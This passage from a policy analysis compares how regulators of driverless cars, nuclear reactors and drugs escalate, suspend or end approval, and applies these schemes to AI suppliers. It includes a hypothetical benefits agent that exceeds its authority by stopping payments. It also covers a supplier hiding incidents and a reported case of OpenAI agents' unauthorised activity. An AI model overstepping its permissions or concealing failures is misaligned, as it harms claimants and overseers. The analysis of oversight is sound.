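No other drug was approved for the same use, which was a strong reason to go slowly. The FDA still concluded that patients did not need a drug that no longer had good evidence that it worked and carried some risk of side effects such as blood clots. It also refused to give the company time to wind down sales.

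A law passed in December 2022 was meant to prevent a repeat. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. It must also set conditions for the trial, and it receives a progress report every six months. A company that does not pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law, and the FDA can withdraw approval for that reason alone. Instead of a formal hearing, the company now gets written reasons, a meeting, a chance to appeal to the head of the agency and, if it asks, advice from an outside committee. The public can also comment.

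The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and took about seven and a half months from notice to final decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States. The law also can't do much to shorten trials. Makena had been on sale for eight years before anyone knew that the second trial had failed.

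### What counts most in each scheme

| | California's driverless cars | NRC reactor oversight | FDA accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A judgement about unreasonable risk, so one severe crash can be enough | Added chance of core damage, even if no accident happened | Whether the trial confirmed the benefit |
| Recurrence | Whether other cars could do the same; the company must show how it fixed the problem | Several findings, or one long-lasting weakness, bring a stronger response | Plays little part; one failed trial can be enough |
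| Candour | Misrepresenting safety information allows an immediate suspension | Separate penalties for false statements | False advertising is a ground for withdrawal |
| Users' need | Not a listed factor, but restrictions let some of the service continue | The NRC can delay a required shutdown in rare cases, such as severe weather that threatens the power supply | Important at approval, but did not save Makena |

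An official following California's rules could respond to the hospital's late audit by giving the supplier 30 days' notice and then limiting the assistant to one ward. An official following the NRC's approach would allow extra time but treat the drug warnings as broken if the audit never came. One following the FDA's approach would mainly ask whether the supplier had seriously tried to get the audit done.

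Formal rules give users' need less weight than one might expect. In practice, how much users need a product often depends on what else is available. San Francisco's passengers could take a taxi or a Waymo, a rival driverless car that kept running, so suspending Cruise caused them little inconvenience. Makena's patients had no approved alternative, but the drug apparently did nothing for them. The hospital's case is harder than either, because its assistant probably prevents some injuries and staff would have to do the work themselves without it.

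### Where the comparison with AI fails

A supplier can replace an AI model overnight, whereas a drug remains the same molecule and a reactor's operator has to assess changes to the plant and sometimes needs the NRC's approval for them. Even the rules for self-driving cars do not handle software changes well. California requires an amended application, and usually another 25,000 test miles, if a company wants to drive in a new area or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. A new version of the driving software does not by itself trigger this requirement. NHTSA's order did require Cruise to summarise updates that would affect its cars' driving, which seems a reasonable minimum for an AI supplier too, although a regulator cannot tell from a summary whether the old test results still apply.

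The licensed product also has a fairly narrow job. A reactor makes electricity, and a permit for a driverless car names the roads and conditions it covers. Drugs are less tightly limited, since doctors can prescribe them for purposes the FDA has not approved, but the doctors still know which illness they are treating. A general-purpose model may draft wills and debug a bank's software, and no regulator could test all its uses in advance or say which of them one failure affects. These licensing schemes are a better guide for the hospital's assistant than for the model it runs on, because the assistant is much more like a licensed product. This difference also weakens the argument that AI developers should be licensed because nuclear power and medicines are.

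The lack of an agreed measure of risk is probably the hardest problem. The NRC's colours are based on decades of records about how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Even so, its estimates are uncertain, and two competent analysts can put the same finding on different sides of a threshold. Self-driving cars have nothing comparable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that there is no single overarching safety standard for automated driving. The department also dropped its best-known statistic, the number of times a car's self-driving mode was switched off, because the count included routine and cautious interventions and revealed little about safety. The count made companies look worse if their drivers took over at the first sign of trouble.

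AI developers could create the same problem if a regulator counted refused requests or reported jailbreaks. A model's failure rate, unlike a pump's, can also go out of date as soon as attackers share a new jailbreak. Until researchers agree on better measures, an AI regulator that copied the NRC's colour ratings would largely have to guess its thresholds, and companies would have good grounds to dispute them.

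## When is ending better than repairing, restricting or suspending?

Ending an arrangement is better when the replacement would do less harm than the existing system could do under tighter limits, or when nobody can believe the supplier any more. Ending is usually the wrong first response to a partial failure, because whatever takes over the work will have faults too. Most contracts and licensing schemes could allow several milder responses, which this table lists roughly from mildest to harshest.

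| Response | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | A known fault that does little harm and that the supplier admits | Costs the supplier little if it never finishes the work |
| Extra audits | Doubt about the cause, or about the supplier's figures | Does not reduce harm in the meantime |
| Fee reduction or fine | Late or skipped duties, especially if skipping them saved money | A rich supplier may treat it as a cost of doing business |
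| Narrower scope | A fault confined to one task, permission or group of users | Somebody has to know where the fault is |
| Return to an earlier stage | A system that is safe only with closer human checking | Needs staff who still have the time and skill to check |
| Suspension | A serious danger whose cause or extent is unknown | Users lose the service, so pressure to restart builds quickly |
| Termination or revocation | A danger that nothing milder reduces enough, or a dishonest supplier | Hard to reverse, and usually ends the supplier's remaining safety duties |

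Nobody has to apply these remedies in order. Narrowing the system's scope protects next week's patients, while a fine at most makes the supplier more careful next year, so the hospital can restrict use first and argue about money later. A late report that caused no harm might justify a fee reduction and no restriction.

Correction plans work better with a deadline and a known next step. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes US defence guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. It treats compliance as a material requirement, so the department has a contractual basis to act if the contractor fails to make the required correction. The guidance is about political bias, but the same procedure would suit many safety faults.

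### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory of how to choose among these responses is in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's powers in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, prosecutes, suspends the licence, and finally revokes it. The base is wide because most cases should be resolved by persuasion.

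The pyramid is based on tit for tat, a strategy from game theory. In a single encounter, a company may gain by cheating a trusting regulator, and a regulator may gain by being tough on a company that cooperates. But if both do this every time, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Under tit for tat, the regulator cooperates first, punishes a company that cheats, and cooperates again once the company complies. The company can exploit the regulator's trust only briefly, and one lapse does not lead to permanent conflict.

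Ayres and Braithwaite also had a less mathematical reason for mixing persuasion and punishment. Braithwaite had interviewed managers and watched inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that the same people often cared about both profit and doing the right thing. When managers are thinking about profit, they will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that only punishes will insult those who were already trying to comply.

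The pyramid also explains why a regulator whose only power is revocation can be weak. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that its owners may not believe the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no ordinary army. An AI customer, such as a hospital, has the same problem if its contract offers only termination. The supplier could deliver every audit two months late, fairly confident that the hospital would not shut down six wards over one late audit.

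A company may still drag out negotiations if delay saves it money. The enforcement pyramid deals with this only if delay also brings rising penalties or more frequent inspections. Starting with persuasion makes sense only if everyone could tolerate the first failure. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator should start near the top of the pyramid.

### Does escalation work?

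The evidence on responsive regulation is mixed. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a systematic review, found 24 direct assessments of the approach. It did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how officials applied it, or there was no clear difference. Half of the favourable results included no numbers, and many studies were done only a few years after the change they assessed.

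*Responsive regulation (4)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020), a summary by the same researcher, is more useful on when the approach works. The approach should work better when the regulator and the company expect to deal with each other repeatedly and the company knows that the regulator will follow through. A regulator's reputation for softness probably weakens compliance across an industry. Officials may also pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones, which in AI could mean punishing late paperwork while leaving a dangerous model alone because its faults are hard to prove.

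Some regulators have succeeded by starting with strict enforcement and relaxing it later, the reverse of the usual pyramid. In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, local officials enforced a new energy efficiency rule strictly at first, then became more flexible as they learned which firms were willing to comply. *Responsive regulation in practice* counts this among the cases with substantial gains. The same approach, which the hospital's staged contract also follows, may suit AI because a regulator knows least about a supplier at the beginning.

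The best numbers come from the enforcement of American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts serious and repeat offenders on a high-priority list, which brings more inspections and higher fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas oil refinery that joined the list in 2011 after workers closed the wrong valve and caused a leak. The fine for a minor release in 2012 was double what it would have been if the refinery had not been on the list. The refinery left the list in 2013, after two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring.

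The three economists used seven years of records on inspections, fines and investments at nearly every plant in the most polluting industries to estimate what each of these cost the plants. They then simulated what plants would do if fines did not rise as a plant's record worsened. In the final version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, removing this escalation raises pollution damage by 164 per cent if total fines stay the same. To keep the damage constant, the agency would have to raise fines by 519 per cent.

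This result comes from a simulation, so it depends on assumptions about how plants make decisions. Pollution is also easier to measure than most AI risks, and a refinery lasts for decades while an AI model may last for months. Still, the result supports treating a second failure more harshly than the first. Blundell and colleagues also found that an even steeper rise in fines would have made little difference, which is a reason not to assume that harsher penalties always work better.

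### Six serious errors in 300,000 cases

Suppose an AI agent handles 50,000 benefit claims a month for a welfare department. In its first six months, it seriously exceeded its authority in 6 of 300,000 cases, for example by stopping a person's payments when it was only allowed to recommend doing so. The contract has 12 months left. At that rate, the department should expect 12 more such errors in the remaining 600,000 cases.

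If the contract ended now, the claims would go back to human caseworkers, who make comparable errors in 1 of every 20,000 cases, or about 30 in the same 600,000 cases. Ending it would therefore add about 18 serious errors, even though it would look like the cautious decision.

Six errors are a small sample, so the 95 per cent range for the agent's true error rate is wide. It corresponds to between about 4 and 26 expected errors over the remaining year. Even the top of that range is below the 30 expected from caseworkers, but the comparison also depends on a reliable figure for them. If many caseworkers left when the agent arrived, their replacements' error rate may at first be higher than 1 in 20,000. Slower decisions could also leave people without money for weeks.

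Letting the agent continue unchanged is probably not the best choice either. Suppose all six errors happened when the agent tried to recover overpayments, which make up a tenth of its cases. Its error rate on those is 6 in 30,000, or four times the caseworkers' rate. If caseworkers took over the overpayments, they would make about three errors in 60,000 cases. The agent would keep the other 540,000 cases. It has made no serious errors in 270,000 cases of that kind, which suggests at most six over the remaining year. The total would be between three and nine errors, fewer than if the agent continued unchanged or the contract ended.

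Suppose the department discovers that the supplier hid some earlier incidents. The agent loses its advantage if it really made 15 serious errors in the first six months. If a whistleblower reveals four hidden incidents, the known total rises to ten and the forecast to 20, so the agent keeps its advantage. But the supplier may have hidden more. If it had reported only one incident in three, the true total would be 18 and the forecast 36.

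The department could check the agent's work itself, but it would need about 60,000 checked cases without a serious error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent is better than the caseworkers. An agent as good as the supplier first claimed would still have about a 70 per cent chance of making at least one such error in that many cases. Unless the department has its own complete logs and can search them for unauthorised actions, ending the contract may well be the better choice, even though the agent still has the better record on known errors.

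The answer can also change if one error could be catastrophic. Suppose the agent can change payment rules for everybody at once, which no single caseworker can do. A mistake could then stop payments to 100,000 people. If each stopped payment counts as one serious error, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake in the remaining year adds 100 expected errors. This brings the agent's total to 112, compared with 30 for the caseworkers. Even a 1 in 5,000 chance would favour the caseworkers.

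The agent's good record gives the department little reassurance. After 300,000 cases without a catastrophe, the department can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100,000 cases, and at that rate it should expect six catastrophes in the remaining 600,000. The department should suspend the agent until the supplier has limited it to changing one claim at a time, and end the contract if the supplier can't do that.

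The resulting rule is to end an arrangement when no lesser measure brings expected harm below that of the best replacement, or when the supplier's reports can no longer be trusted. It rests on several assumptions:

- Somebody has put the different harms on one scale, including delays and the risks of switching.
- A replacement exists, and its failure rate is known about as well as the system's own.
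- Past failures are a fair guide to the remaining period, so the supplier has not replaced the model or changed its work.
- The supplier is the main source of information about failures. If the customer can count them independently, it can compare the harms directly, and a lie need not end the contract.
- The customer or regulator has a legal right to end the arrangement, and no law forbids it to continue.

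The second assumption often fails. An organisation that logs everything its AI agent does may know little about the mistakes its staff made before it began using the agent, which will make the agent look worse than it is. Because the rule compares averages, a regulator may also want a separate limit on the chance of disaster that applies however many ordinary errors the agent prevents.

### A supplier too important to cut off

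Some customers have no replacement ready, and the supplier usually knows it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had this problem with a medical records system, which is ordinary software, not an AI agent. RealClearPolitics' *Washington Keeps Rewarding Oracle* (2026), a strongly critical opinion piece, says the department awarded a ten-year, $10 billion contract in 2018 to Cerner, which Oracle later bought. At one medical centre, the system sent more than 11,000 clinical orders to the wrong place. According to the article, it contributed to four deaths. The department stopped introducing it at new sites in 2023. By November 2026, only 19 of the department's 170 medical centres had the system, and the government had given Oracle another $17 billion and three more years.

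Oracle and the department told senators that the price had to change because the size, scope, timeline and product had all changed, according to *'I'm not here to declare victory'* (Will, 2026). That may be true, but a supplier that gets more money after a serious failure has little reason to fear the next one. Still, a hospital can't work without medical records, so the critics' comparison with a handyman whom anyone would fire is too simple. In a staged rollout, the customer can refuse to open new sites, as the department did in 2023, which is much easier than removing the system from old ones.

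Britain's National Health Service could end its data contract with the American company Palantir in March 2027 but will keep it until March 2029. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that choosing a successor will take about 18 months, starting in the second half of 2027. Critics object mainly on ethical grounds and because of Palantir's other customers, so this is not a case of a safety failure. But it shows that a right to end a contract early is of little use if the search for a replacement starts after the date when that right can be used.

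Ending an arrangement in a hurry has its own risks. In *State Department's push to cancel hundreds of contracts left behind a trail*, Newhouse (2026) reports that a watchdog found a series of mistakes in the department's mass cancellations.

Customers can prepare to end a contract while they are still on good terms with the supplier. A clause for US government purchases of language models, in force since 19 October 2026, covers exit planning, the return of data, and notice of incidents and model changes. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor remains responsible even if another company controls the model. The welfare department could also keep sending one claim in 20 to caseworkers. That would cost money, but the department would still have trained staff if it had to end the contract.

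### Why would a supplier report its own failures?

A supplier that expects to lose its contract over any serious incident has a reason to hide one. Suppose the benefits contract is worth £10 million in future profit, and the department would discover a hidden incident 30 per cent of the time. If the department ends the contract whether the incident is reported or discovered, reporting costs the supplier £10 million and hiding costs it £3 million on average. The supplier is better off reporting only if a reported incident costs it less than £3 million. If the department improved its checks and found 60 per cent of hidden incidents, it could impose a penalty of up to £6 million for a reported one without giving the supplier a financial reason to hide it.

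Harsh penalties may also discourage a supplier from looking for failures, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed. The EPA had this problem in the 1980s, when it encouraged companies to audit themselves but offered no reward for reporting what they found. After several companies found their own violations and received severe penalties, the agency adopted a new policy in 1995. *Responsive regulation in practice* explains that a company can now get much lower civil penalties and avoid prosecution if it finds a violation voluntarily, discloses it, corrects it and prevents it from happening again.

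The last two requirements matter because a supplier that could avoid every consequence by reporting an incident would report everything and fix very little. After the third apology and the third new deadline, it could reasonably assume that the department would never enforce the contract. Reducing the penalty for reported failures, but by less each time the same failure recurs, would keep some reward for honesty without making the promise worthless.

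Inspectors face a similar trade-off. Ayres and Braithwaite found that inspectors who acted like police officers learned little, while friendly ones often got tips from staff. But staff had more reason to talk to an agency they thought might punish somebody than to one that never punished anyone, because those who helped were less likely to be punished.

### Should termination be automatic?

An automatic clause ends the contract when a stated event happens, regardless of anyone's opinion at the time. There is a strong case for one when the customer will become more dependent over time. The welfare department can walk away when it signs because it still has its caseworkers. A year later it may not have them, and its officials will find reasons to give the supplier another chance. An automatic clause lets them decide while they are still free to do so. Ayres and Braithwaite compare compulsory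 punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it, so the enemy knows the army can't retreat. An automatic clause also protects officials from lobbying and applies the same rule to famous and unknown suppliers.

But a customer can nearly always reverse this kind of termination. If the contract ends on Monday and the department still needs the agent, it can sign a new one on Tuesday. People also avoid applying penalties that seem too harsh. Ayres and Braithwaite describe police officers who decline to arrest drunk drivers when prison is mandatory. An official could similarly record a serious incident as a moderate one. In the benefits case, a clause that ended the contract after five serious errors would have led to 18 more.

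The case for discretion is that nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance. The same six errors could justify a small restriction, a suspension or an immediate end, depending on their cause, the alternatives and the supplier's honesty. There is some evidence that officials use discretion well. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) estimated that pollution inspections chosen by a regulator in India reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This was despite the regulator's poor information about which plants polluted most. But choosing which plant to inspect is easier than deciding to close one, and according to the reviews of responsive regulation, discretion can lead to inconsistency and favouritism.

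Mild steps should probably be automatic, while termination should usually be left to the department's discretion. After a second serious error, for example, the agent could automatically lose its power to act without human approval. The department could reverse this within a day if it turned out to be an overreaction. The same error could also oblige the department to start looking for another supplier, which would make a later threat to leave much more believable.

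Falsifying test results is the best candidate for automatic termination, because a supplier can always avoid doing it. Even then, the contract should allow time to hand over the work, or claimants will suffer for the supplier's dishonesty.

### What should govern a restart?

Whoever suspends a system should, when suspending it, write down the conditions for restarting it. Otherwise the suspension may end because people are tired of it, or continue after the danger has passed. The conditions should name who decides on the restart, preferably someone who isn't losing money during the suspension. They should also set a date by which the supplier must meet them or lose the contract, since a suspended system that nobody is fixing can delay the search for a replacement.

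The supplier should have to explain the cause and show that the fix works. Restarting on a small scale would limit the damage, but the welfare department would learn almost nothing about whether the fault is gone. If the agent resumed at 5,000 claims a month and still failed at its old rate, the department would expect only one serious error every ten months. A better test would be to recreate the six incidents in a copy of the system, vary the details, and run them several hundred times. Someone other than the supplier should choose the variations.

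Fixing the last known fault may not be enough. OpenAI's September incident came only weeks after the pause that Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. When OpenAI resumed work in October, it barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This was a better restart condition because it did not rely on finding every flaw first, and it removed something the models did not strictly need. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which gave the organisations a chance to check their systems.

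A restarted system should therefore have fewer permissions than before and regain the others one at a time. Extra monitoring should continue until the supplier has taken a step that justifies ending it, as the Texas refinery did with its new equipment. The conditions should also specify which events would stop the system again. For the benefits agent, one more unauthorised change to a claimant's payments might be enough, with caseworkers ready to take over the same morning.
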